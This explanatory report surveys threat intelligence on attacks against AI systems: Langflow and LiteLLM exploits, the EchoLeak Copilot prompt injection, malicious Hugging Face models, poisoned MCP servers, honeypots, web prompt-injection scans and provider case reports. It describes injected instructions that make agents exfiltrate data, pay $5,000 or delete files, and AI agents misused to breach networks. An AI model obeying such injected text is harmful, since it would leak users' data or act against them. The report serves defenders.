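CISA also edits KEV entries without announcing the changes, for instance when it learns that a ransomware group has used a flaw. 0dayNews checks the lists kept by CISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL every hour and logs each difference. In November it recorded ENISA removing a flaw one day after adding it. If a SOC imports such a list once and never refreshes it, its copy will gradually become outdated.

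### From disclosure to attack

The time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation varies widely. In the table, "by" marks the date of a KEV entry, so the attacks may have begun earlier.

| Flaw | Made public | First known exploitation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | November 2023 | September 2023 | Attacks began about two months earlier |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Early April 2025 | By 5 May 2025 | About four weeks at most |
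| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | 11 June 2025 | None known | None |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | About 20 hours |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | April 2026 | By 8 June 2026 | Ten weeks at most |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | July 2026 | By 5 August 2026 | Five weeks at most |

The 20-hour figure comes from Sysdig. According to Techzine, Sysdig found that attackers began scanning for vulnerable Langflow servers after about 20 hours, exploited them within 21 and were collecting configuration and database files after 24. Nobody had published working attack code, so the attackers apparently built their own from the advisory. Help Net Security mentions a less likely possibility, that they had also studied the earlier fix.

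Sysdig calls how quickly attackers exploited Langflow part of a structural shift from months to hours, but Garrity's numbers give less support to that. About 200 CVEs reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The median time from publication to listing fell from 120 days to 80, which is still nearly three months. Langflow is better understood as an extreme case because it is popular, people often put it on the open internet, and a single web request was enough to take over a server.

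The attackers mostly wanted what they would want from any server. After the 2025 flaw, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys reported remote control sessions and programs that mine cryptocurrency. In 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers try to reach neighbouring machines and collect credentials. The credentials probably included keys to OpenAI and Claude accounts, the only one of these targets specific to AI.

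One of the groups attacking Langflow misused another AI system to do it. The Hacker News reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker directed an agent running on the DeepSeek model against exposed systems, and that the agent researched other flaws to try after restrictive Langflow settings blocked its attempts on CVE-2026-33017. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the attacker's automated and manual work.

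Attackers have kept finding new ways to exploit Langflow despite its maintainers' repeated fixes. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, that lets outsiders run code without logging in. A SOC that treats each CVE as a separate emergency could reasonably ask whether Langflow should be reachable from the internet at all.

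### Ray and the disputed record

Ray spreads AI workloads across many machines. Its maker, Anyscale, designed it to accept jobs from anyone who can reach its job interface, assuming operators would keep that interface inside a trusted network. Researchers reported this as a flaw, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale replied that the behaviour was intended and documented, and the CVE record is marked as disputed by the vendor.

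In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters since September 2023 to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. It named the campaign ShadowRay, partly because the dispute over the flaw's CVE had made the flaw easy to miss. Some scanners leave out disputed CVEs, and there was no patch to prompt a warning. Oligo reported a second wave of attacks in November 2025.

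Anyscale's argument has some merit, since many programs are safe only behind a firewall, and a CVE for each would make the others hard to find. But the dispute was about who was to blame, and defenders needed to know only whether outsiders could submit jobs. When a CVE is marked "disputed", a SOC should therefore check how its own copy of the software is set up. It should keep checking after any update, since a fully updated cluster can still be open to the internet.

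### EchoLeak and the flaw with nothing to patch

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential text to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

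The Aim Security researchers who discovered EchoLeak reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June, when Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers. The flaw received a CVE number because Microsoft had decided in 2024 to publish CVEs for serious flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action.

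The first question about a CVE is usually whether the organization runs the vulnerable version. For EchoLeak, Copilot customers couldn't check this, because Microsoft ran the only version and had already changed it. Companies using Copilot could still use the record to search old mail for similar messages. Companies building their own assistants could learn from it that a model able to send data out shouldn't receive a stranger's email and a confidential file together. Microsoft's statement that nobody was affected rests largely on records that customers can't inspect, so EchoLeak is best recorded as a proven method with no known attacker.

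### Where CVE stops fitting

The CVE Program's rules, in force since August 2024, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition makes no exception for AI. EchoLeak met the definition because it was a weakness in an identifiable product and exposed confidential data.

CWE, MITRE's companion catalogue of weakness types, added an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. The entry places the weakness in how the product assembles its prompts, which a developer can change, for example by removing a tool or keeping untrusted pages out of a sensitive task.

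A jailbreak that works on the model alone is harder to record. Suppose a reworded request gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot three times in ten. A CVE record would need a list of affected versions, but the provider may change the model without announcing a new version. The record would also need a fix, but further training might only lower the success rate to one in a hundred. And if the forbidden answer is offensive rather than confidential, it isn't obvious which property the jailbreak harms: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone could still write a CVE record, but readers couldn't use it to determine whether a particular deployment was safe.

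Krawczyk and colleagues describe a proposal by Pispa and colleagues that fits such cases better. It records whether the weakness arises in development, training or deployment, and which qualities it affects, such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. It also rates the severity of the result on a seven-level scale, from normal functioning to actions that the attacker fully directs. The scheme could describe the jailbreak, but it has no field for how often the attack succeeds, which a defender would most like to know. A scanner also couldn't match the record to anything installed.

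### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Attackers can put malicious commands in model files. Many models come in files that use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and a program that loads a pickle file may run commands contained in it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face whose files, when loaded, connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the computer.

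Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the indicators from that investigation: SHA-1 hashes for four files, the names of the two repositories that held them (one is glockr1/ballr7) and an IP address, 107.173.7.141. A SOC can compare the hashes with model files on its own disks and search download records for the repository names, even if the repositories are gone. A connection to the IP address is more alarming because it suggests that the code has already run, but the address is also the indicator most likely to become outdated.

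Each repository has one hash for a PyTorch file and one for a pickle file. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, normally stores a model as an archive containing a pickle file, so the second hash is presumably for that inner file. If so, repacking the archive would change the first hash but not the second, and a SOC that hashes downloaded files without opening them would miss the match.

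The account that published a model can also be an indicator. NSFOCUS examined nine malicious models from a single Hugging Face user, Star23. An analyst could find all nine by searching for that username, whatever their hashes, although an attacker can easily open a new account.

### The LiteLLM packages

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, Python's public package index. Help Net Security thinks the group probably gained access through Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that many developers run automatically when they build software. TeamPCP had compromised Trivy on 19 March and used it to spread code that steals credentials. BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, paused new releases and hired the security company Mandiant to review how it builds them. Researchers at Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments they monitor, though most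 of those copies were presumably genuine.

For the same reason, the name "LiteLLM" is useless as an indicator. An analyst needs the exact version, preferably the hash of the package file, and the date on which each machine installed it. The domain that the malicious code contacts also helps. Upgrading doesn't undo the harm, because the code may already have copied every key that the gateway held.

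Version labels were unreliable too. TeamPCP moved existing labels for one of Trivy's components so that they pointed to malicious code. A build script that used the same version label as the day before could therefore download different code. The code's hash would have changed, so this is one case where a hash's sensitivity to small changes helps defenders.

Malicious code sometimes gets a CVE number even though it isn't a programming mistake. The Trivy compromise received CVE-2026-33634 so that security teams could track its consequences, and CISA added it to its KEV catalog. OSV gives malicious packages their own identifiers, which begin with "MAL". A SOC that already checks its software against OSV can therefore get warnings about both vulnerabilities and malicious packages from one feed.

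### Agent skills and tool servers

Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) describes attackers placing malicious entries in marketplaces for agent skills and writing packages meant to fool AI coding assistants rather than human programmers. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Cyble sells threat intelligence, and its summary combines these attacks with a much longer account of criminals who use AI, so its general claims about growth are weak evidence about skills in particular.

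Analysts can identify the scripts in a skill by their hashes and the network addresses they contact, as with any other program. The instructions are harder to identify, because an attacker can rephrase them without changing what the agent does. The publisher's account and any download addresses in the instructions are probably better indicators than the wording.

Tool servers, such as MCP servers, can do harm while appearing to work normally. In September 2025 Koi described postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. After several harmless versions, its author added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The useful indicators were the package's name, the version that introduced the change and the recipient's address. An analyst could search mail logs for that address without knowing anything about agents.

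### Exact and fuzzy hashes

Exact hashes such as SHA-1 are designed to change unpredictably when even one byte of a file changes, so that tampering can be detected. When two files have different hashes, comparing the hashes therefore doesn't show whether the files are nearly identical or unrelated.

Fuzzy hashing, a form of similarity hashing, is designed to give similar files similar fingerprints. One method, TLSH, moves a five-byte window along the file and uses the bytes in the window to increase the counts in 128 buckets. It then records only which quartile each bucket's count falls in. A small edit changes few of the counts, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. Comparing two fingerprints gives a distance, which is at or near zero for nearly identical files.

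Another method, LZJD, breaks each file into a set of byte sequences, much as a compression program does, and measures how far the sets overlap:

similarity = sequences in both sets ÷ sequences in either set

If a file yields 1,000 sequences and an altered copy keeps 950 of them and adds 50 new ones, the two files share 950 of 1,050 sequences, a similarity of about 0.90. Real implementations compare only a sample of the sequences to save time.

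Krawczyk and colleagues cite work that used these methods to group and search large collections of files. They have no such result for model files, where the methods may work poorly. A model file might hold five gigabytes of weights and two kilobytes of malicious code, which is 0.00004% of the file. Comparing fuzzy hashes of whole files would then show the malicious copy as almost identical to the harmless original, and would show no resemblance between two different models carrying the same code. Retraining can also alter nearly every weight slightly, making closely related models look unrelated.

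Hashing only the part of the file that can run commands would probably work better, because that part resembles the malware these methods were developed for. But a SOC can't do this with existing intelligence, because nobody can calculate a fuzzy hash from a published SHA-1. Researchers who still have the malicious files would need to publish the fuzzy hashes.

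## Honeypots, web scans and customer telemetry

In June 2026, CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42271 as exploited but didn't describe the attacks. The cloud security company Wiz recorded some of them on its decoy servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from August 2026, describes attackers submitting a fake configuration for a tool server, which made LiteLLM download and run a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz also published the address of the download server and the folder where the attackers put the miner, and a SOC can search for both.

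Researchers observe attacks on AI systems directly in three ways. They set up decoys and search web pages for planted instructions, and security companies study telemetry from their customers' networks. Each method covers only part of an attack. For example, a web scan can find an injected prompt but not the AI agents that read it.

### Injected prompts on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each match by its purpose and by whether it seemed out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the raw matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

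Many of the remaining injections were harmless. Some were pranks, including one that told AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to their summaries, recommend their business or stay away. One injection tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number aimed to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions prompts asking an AI to email credentials to the attacker. Others told the AI to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025.

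Between November 2025 and February 2026, malicious detections rose by 32%. Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of each month's archive, and a larger archive would yield more detections even if attackers did nothing new. Without absolute counts, the percentage can't support the claim in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

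The scan used Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it covered little of the major social networks. Google plans to study those separately. Web scans also don't cover private email, so none could have found EchoLeak.

Common Crawl can also miss servers that no other page links to. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study, therefore combines part of the October 2025 archive with 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers selected snapshots that matched at least one suspicious pattern and validated them afterwards, so the 3,346 are candidates rather than confirmed injections.

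Unit 42 searched Palo Alto Networks' telemetry and described 12 cases in detail. The most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not report the total behind these percentages either. It rated severity by the attacker's apparent intent, because defenders rarely see which injections succeed. It therefore rated a one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database "critical", although there is no sign that an AI with access to a database ever read it.

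Unit 42's best evidence of criminal intent is a scam page first reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The seller had an obvious motive, unlike most of the other authors. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use.

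The security company Forcepoint published the results of a similar hunt in the same week as Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten sites and takes them more seriously than Google probably would. One prompt is an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so the page may well be a puzzle. Another sits under the label "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is there to fool anyone who inspects the code, but whoever wrote it may have been joking. Sewani also infers organised tooling from similar wording on different sites, which is possible, but the wording could also be similar because people copy jokes from each other.

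Unit 42 and Forcepoint both include the site perceptivepumpkin, so adding their cases together would count it twice. Hidden text on the site tells an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani calls the prompt a weapon "intended for immediate execution", but neither company reports that any agent made the payment.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to record attacks. It has no real users, so almost every visitor is worth studying, and its operator can watch what visitors do after connecting.

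GreyNoise, a company that sells data about internet scanning, set up decoy MCP servers in 2025. One was open to anyone, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's machine with a key left exposed. Scanners found all of them within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a short commentary, points out that GreyNoise hadn't tested publishing a server's code on GitHub, a likely route to the server. The commentator also found it strange that the decoys hadn't picked up security vendors' own internet-wide scans.

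A similar experiment in mid-2026 had a very different result. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes how unnamed researchers left an MCP server open to the internet from May to July. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read 255 files and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. The two experiments used different bait, so comparing them doesn't show how fast attacks grew, but by 2026 some attackers had clearly learned to use an MCP server to run commands and look for secrets.

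Ordinary servers get the same scans. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) found scans for MCP servers and AI assistants' credentials in 14 days of logs from a small web host, whose sites included a WordPress site and a devotional site. The senders were probably trying addresses indiscriminately rather than picking out companies known to use AI.

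Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes decoys that imitated model servers, gateways and agents. The decoys recorded attempts to exploit another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, within five days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. Nearly 600 requests followed over six weeks from only eight addresses, progressing from simple probes to attempts to run commands on the server. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) says the attacks began on the day of the patch, but the two accounts could both be right if the patch came a few days after the disclosure.

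CISA did not add that flaw to KEV until 18 November. Expert Insights had covered Zenity's findings on 1 July, so a SOC that followed research on decoys had over four months' more warning than one that waited for KEV. Zenity builds its own detection rules from these recordings.

In a second campaign, more than 20 addresses made almost 3,000 attempts to make LiteLLM send its master key and its customers' model keys to an outside server. Wiz saw attackers try to get the same master key by querying LiteLLM's memory. It also saw attackers use a separate flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let them in with any access token, even a single letter.

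Wiz also reports prompt injection against its decoy agents, but this evidence is weaker because Wiz never captured the prompts. The decoys recorded AI software running a command that contacted an attacker's address, and some of these sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. An ordinary flaw that lets outsiders run code could leave similar records. Wiz inferred the prompts' likely wording from published examples and labels the result a reconstruction.

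### Theft and resale of model access

The most active visitors to decoy model servers appear to want free use of expensive models. GreyNoise ran decoys of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. On 28 December 2025, two IP addresses began testing whether the decoys gave access to more than 73 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The test questions were harmless, such as how many states the United States has, presumably to find out which model would answer without setting off an alarm. GreyNoise thinks the senders were looking for misconfigured proxies that would pass requests on to paid services.

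Cohen and Fogel (2026), of the AI security company Pillar, describe in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* how such access might be sold. In their account, scanners find exposed model servers, and machines linked to the site silver.inc test them two to eight hours later. Silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. They trace the site to someone using the alias "Hecker", whose greeting appears on its administration page.

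The word "operation" overstates the link between the scanners and silver.inc. The link rests largely on timing, and Cohen and Fogel allow that silver.inc may simply be reading public scan results. Their longer version attributes the 35,000 sessions in their summary to several attackers, not just silver.inc, and by late January a separate search for MCP servers accounted for 60% of the traffic.

Pillar and GreyNoise may also have recorded some of the same activity. Pillar recommends blocking every address that starts with 204.76.203, which includes one of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, 204.76.203.125. Either both companies observed the same group, or two groups rented servers from the same host. Until someone establishes which, the reports don't count as independent confirmation of each other.

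Other thieves start with stolen cloud credentials. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* described attackers running Claude 3 Opus through other people's accounts on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. In a later case, Sysdig traced an intruder who found credentials in publicly readable storage, moved through 19 identities in the victim's Amazon account, used the victim's Bedrock models and started machines with graphics processors to train models. This case is stronger evidence than any decoy session because a real customer lost control of their account.

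The MCP decoy in OffSeq's summary connects the two routes. Intruders took three credentials, presumably planted as bait, from the decoy and later tried them on a live Amazon account. In two of the three cases, they called Bedrock models.

Zenity recorded one group of thieves running a workflow with five AI sub-agents and using a decoy as a fallback for when its paid credits ran out. Another intruder used a decoy to run Strix, an AI agent made for security testing, against a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The second case involved both an attack on an AI system, when the intruder took over the decoy, and misuse of that system against the shop. If a company's model server were hijacked this way, the shop might reasonably treat the company as the attacker.

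Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that sellers on underground forums offer access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. These advertisements don't prove that the keys work or that the sellers stole them, but they are consistent with what the decoys recorded.

### When a session counts as an attack

Companies that run decoys generally count visits as attacks by default, sometimes even when they have reason to think otherwise. GreyNoise reported 91,403 "attack sessions" against its Ollama decoys, including a campaign it attributes to "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people whom software makers pay for finding flaws).

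GreyNoise based that judgement on the tools used. The visitors tried to make each server contact an outside address, using a public callback service that testers commonly use to confirm a flaw without doing damage. They had 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same fingerprint in their web requests, which indicates a single shared tool. GreyNoise still had doubts, because 1,688 of the sessions came within 48 hours over Christmas, when a tester might expect nobody to be watching.

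Using a callback service doesn't prove that a visitor has good intentions, though. Wiz saw attackers use the same kind of service to confirm that a command had run, and then install a miner. The visitor's next actions are better evidence. Someone who stops after the callback may be a researcher, but installing a miner or using a stolen key rules that out.

GreyNoise attributed the two addresses that tested for models to a professional attacker because both had a history of exploiting other software, involving more than 200 vulnerabilities. This is a sensible inference, although rented servers change hands, so some of that history could belong to earlier customers. GreyNoise suggests that defenders watch for the question about the number of states. Students might ask a school's chatbot the same question, so it would be a much better indicator if it were sent to dozens of model names within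 minutes.

The decoy studies also count different things.

| Decoys | Period | What was counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | Attack sessions | 91,403 |
| Cohen and Fogel, exposed AI services | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | Attack sessions | 35,000 |
| Zenity, model servers, gateways and agents | Overall period not given | Attack attempts | Nearly 10,000 |
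| OffSeq, one MCP server | May to July 2026 | Sources that exploited it | 24 |
| Wiz, LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and others | 90 days | No total given | None |

The two busy addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. Without them the total would be 10,934. The 24 sources on the MCP server carried out more than 1,100 recorded actions, which a company could have reported as over a thousand attacks. Counting sources avoids some of this inflation, though a single attacker can use many addresses, as the campaign with one fingerprint probably did.

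### What Sophos sees in its customers' networks

Sophos sells security software and monitoring to more than 625,000 organisations, and its analysts investigate thousands of incidents a year. Unlike decoys, these customers are real businesses. Sophos concludes that evidence of entirely new types of attack "remains limited rather than absent". Attackers still need a way in, move from machine to machine and have to get stolen data out.

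That conclusion is mainly about criminals who use AI. In Sophos's main case, an attacker had about a dozen AI agents write and test malware inside a customer's network, and they did in days what would normally take weeks. This case of misuse provides little evidence of how often attackers target a company's chatbot or models.

Sophos discusses attacks on AI systems separately and considers developers' tools the most urgent problem. In one campaign, attackers published at least 19 software packages with names resembling those of genuine developer tools. The packages installed a malicious MCP server, and hidden prompts then made the developer's AI assistant collect passwords and keys. This indirect prompt injection reportedly worked in a real attack, something none of the web scans could show.

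Some of the report's findings come from other sources, and some cover only a subset of Sophos's 625,000 customers. Sophos cites GreyNoise and Operation Bizarre Bazaar for attacks on exposed model servers, so the report isn't independent evidence of them. Sophos doesn't say how many of its customers run AI systems or how many of those were attacked. One two-week analysis of its own data produced 81,573 serious alerts, which Sophos describes as an average of fewer than 50 per organisation. If the average was close to 50, the analysis covered roughly 1,600 organisations.

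The telemetry also seldom includes AI prompts, because it comes from computers, firewalls, email, cloud services and login systems. Sophos advises companies to treat prompts as a security log, which suggests that many don't yet. It also admits that telemetry often doesn't show an attacker's use of AI. The evidence may therefore be "limited" partly because the records are incomplete.

Sophos also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because its products detect conventional intrusions and stay valuable if attackers keep behaving conventionally. Zenity and Pillar sell security for AI systems, so they benefit from the impression that attackers are changing their methods. Because these interests conflict, the points on which all three companies agree deserve attention.

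### From an attempt to a compromise

These sources agree most clearly about motive. Attackers who reach AI systems mostly want computing power, credentials or free use of a model, and they usually get in through a software flaw, a missing password or a stolen key. Sophos found thieves selling model keys, Zenity and Wiz watched intruders trying to steal them, and Sysdig investigated an account where the theft had succeeded. By comparison, there is very little evidence that injected web pages have harmed anyone. Unit 42 and Sewani both call such injections "actively weaponized", while Google, also looking at the public web, found mostly pranks and experiments. They disagree largely about what to call a page that may never have affected any AI system.

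The $5,000 prompt works only if an AI agent visits the page, its software passes the hidden text to the model, and the model follows the instructions. The agent also needs access to a PayPal account with enough money and permission to pay without asking its owner. A web scan shows only that the text is on the page. PayPal and the agent's owner could find out whether anyone paid, but they don't publish the scans.

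The operator of a decoy server can see whether an attempted command ran, but also chooses how easy the server is to exploit. The MCP server in OffSeq's summary had no login, yet only 24 of about 1,000 sources exploited it. A login would probably have stopped most of those 24. An organisation that has left an identical server open should still expect intruders within weeks.

Such organisations exist, but nobody knows how many of them attackers have compromised. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes that the MCP standard doesn't require a login, because its designers generally expected servers to run on the user's own machine or inside a trusted network. A scan can count the servers that anyone can reach, but it can't show which ones intruders have already entered. Finding those requires examining the servers themselves, or the records of the companies whose models the intruders used.

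## Case reports from AI companies and investigators

Decoy servers rarely reveal who is behind an attack or what else the attacker is working on. The company whose model the attacker uses may know both, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish cases from their own records. Most of these cases concern misuse of AI rather than attacks on AI systems, and outsiders can rarely check either kind.

### What a provider can see

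A model provider can read an account's prompts and the model's answers, see how the customer pays, and notice when usage changes. It normally can't see inside the network the customer is attacking, or see what the customer asks a competitor's model.

Google sees more of an attacker's activity than most AI companies do because it also runs an email service and owns the incident-response firm Mandiant. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker, UNC6418, who used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the same attacker target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. With only the prompts, Google could have suspected but not confirmed why the attacker wanted this information.

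Prompts sent by malware can also look harmless. HONESTCUE, a malicious program that Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini for short pieces of code and uses them to download and run more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks people are unlikely to judge such a prompt malicious unless they know about the malware that sent it.

A provider can sometimes rule out its own model without being able to identify the one attackers used. In the May issue of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google reports that criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale. Google has high confidence that they used an AI model to find the flaw and write the attack code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, but doesn't name another.

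Some attackers make this harder by spreading their work across providers. UNC5673, a group that Google links to China, used a program called Claude-Relay-Service to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Each provider then sees only part of the group's work, and one account may contain requests from several people.

Victims and outside investigators may have to infer AI's role in an attack from the traces left behind. Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which it inferred from several such traces that AI agents had done most of the work. The agents took the master keys to the victim's cloud AI systems and left an 80-page audit of the victim's security. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* presents more direct evidence. An attacker was using a hacked server as a base, and the server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before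 cleaning the machine. The files showed that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had driven most of the attacks and that OpenAI's Codex had played a smaller part. Neither provider could have seen all of this activity in its own logs.

### What the three companies publish

Google's series grew out of an analysis in January 2025 and has had several issues since. Anthropic publishes both collections of cases and reports on single campaigns. OpenAI periodically reports on accounts it has banned. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft proposed a list of ways attackers use language models, to complement ATLAS. The security researcher Thomas Roccia describes that proposal in *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has copied.

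The table compares publications from each company that deal with particular attacks.

| Publication | Narrative | Technique numbers | Public indicators | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February and May 2026 | Many short cases, with code names for the attackers | ATLAS and ATT&CK in the May issue | A free collection for registered users, announced in February | Told a software maker about the flaw that criminals planned to exploit |
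| Anthropic, November 2025 | One espionage campaign | Some, published in June 2026 | None | Notified affected organisations and worked with authorities |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | One incident involving its own models, with dated updates | None | None | Worked with the main victim and contacted the owners of other services |

Google's indicators are more useful to a SOC partly because many of its cases involve malware or phishing pages, which leave traces that analysts can search for, while a banned account mainly yields prompts and personal details. Its February issue describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange and whose log messages share a distinctive prefix. An analyst can search for that prefix without knowing anything about the attacker's prompts.

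Some AI-related cases offer no good indicator. Criminals got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to produce realistic repair instructions that included a malicious command, then advertised links to the shared conversations. A company can't block the links' web addresses without also blocking the chatbots, so it has to watch for the command running on its computers.

Google's summaries also vary more than its evidence seems to justify, so the individual cases are a better guide. In November 2025, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" because attackers were using malware that called on AI while it ran. Three months later, Google described such malware as experimental and said it had seen no breakthrough. By May 2026, it was describing AI use on an "industrial scale".

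The May issue has separate chapters on AI as a tool for attackers and AI as a target, a distinction more publishers should adopt, but its table of ATLAS techniques mixes the two. Only two of the table's 12 techniques, compromising AI software and jailbreaking, are clearly attacks on an AI system. Most of the others describe criminals obtaining or using AI, for example to clone a journalist's voice.

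### Model extraction and access to accounts

Providers are well placed to notice model extraction, which they often call a distillation attack. Distillation is an ordinary way to train a smaller or cheaper model on another model's answers, and Google sells a service for it. Google considers it an attack when someone does it to Gemini without permission.

In the main example from Google's February issue, the sender used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Because the prompts covered many kinds of task, Google inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning.

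That evidence shows the volume of extraction attempts more clearly than their purpose. Google doesn't name the senders or show a copied model, so outsiders can't tell whether the data ever trained anything. It attributes the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and it saw no direct attacks on its leading models by the state-backed groups it tracked in 2025. Extraction mainly harms the company that paid to develop the model, and Google notes that it doesn't usually endanger the model's ordinary users.

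A bank that has tuned its own model for financial analysis could face the same threat from a competitor. Google advises such companies to monitor access for signs of extraction, but it doesn't say how heavy use must be to count as suspicious. Its figure of 100,000 prompts wouldn't work as a threshold, because a busy customer service chatbot could send that many.

Theft of model access leaves clearer traces. According to the February issue, attackers regularly steal keys from One API and New API, two gateways similar to LiteLLM. Some installations still have their default passwords, and others expose keys through badly protected interfaces. Google also investigated Xanthorox, which ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as a private, custom-built AI for criminals. Google disabled the accounts it could link to the service.

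Other attackers register their own accounts. UNC6201, another group linked to China, tried to use a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them, apparently to exploit free trials. The provider loses money and has to ban a stream of disposable accounts, but no customer's key is stolen, so a SOC outside the provider has nothing to detect.

The May issue also reports how TeamPCP profited from its compromise of LiteLLM. The group used a credential stealer that Google calls SANDCLOCK to take Amazon keys and GitHub tokens from the systems developers use to build software. It then made money from the credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. A company that found the malicious package would have had to check for damage well beyond its AI systems.

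### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study excludes other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques.

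For each account, Anthropic's staff wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The table lists some of these techniques and how many accounts used Claude for each.

| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mainly malware (T1587) | 69% |
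| Disguising files or code (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Anthropic thinks the small minority who used Claude inside a victim's network deserve more attention. To rank them, it devised the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

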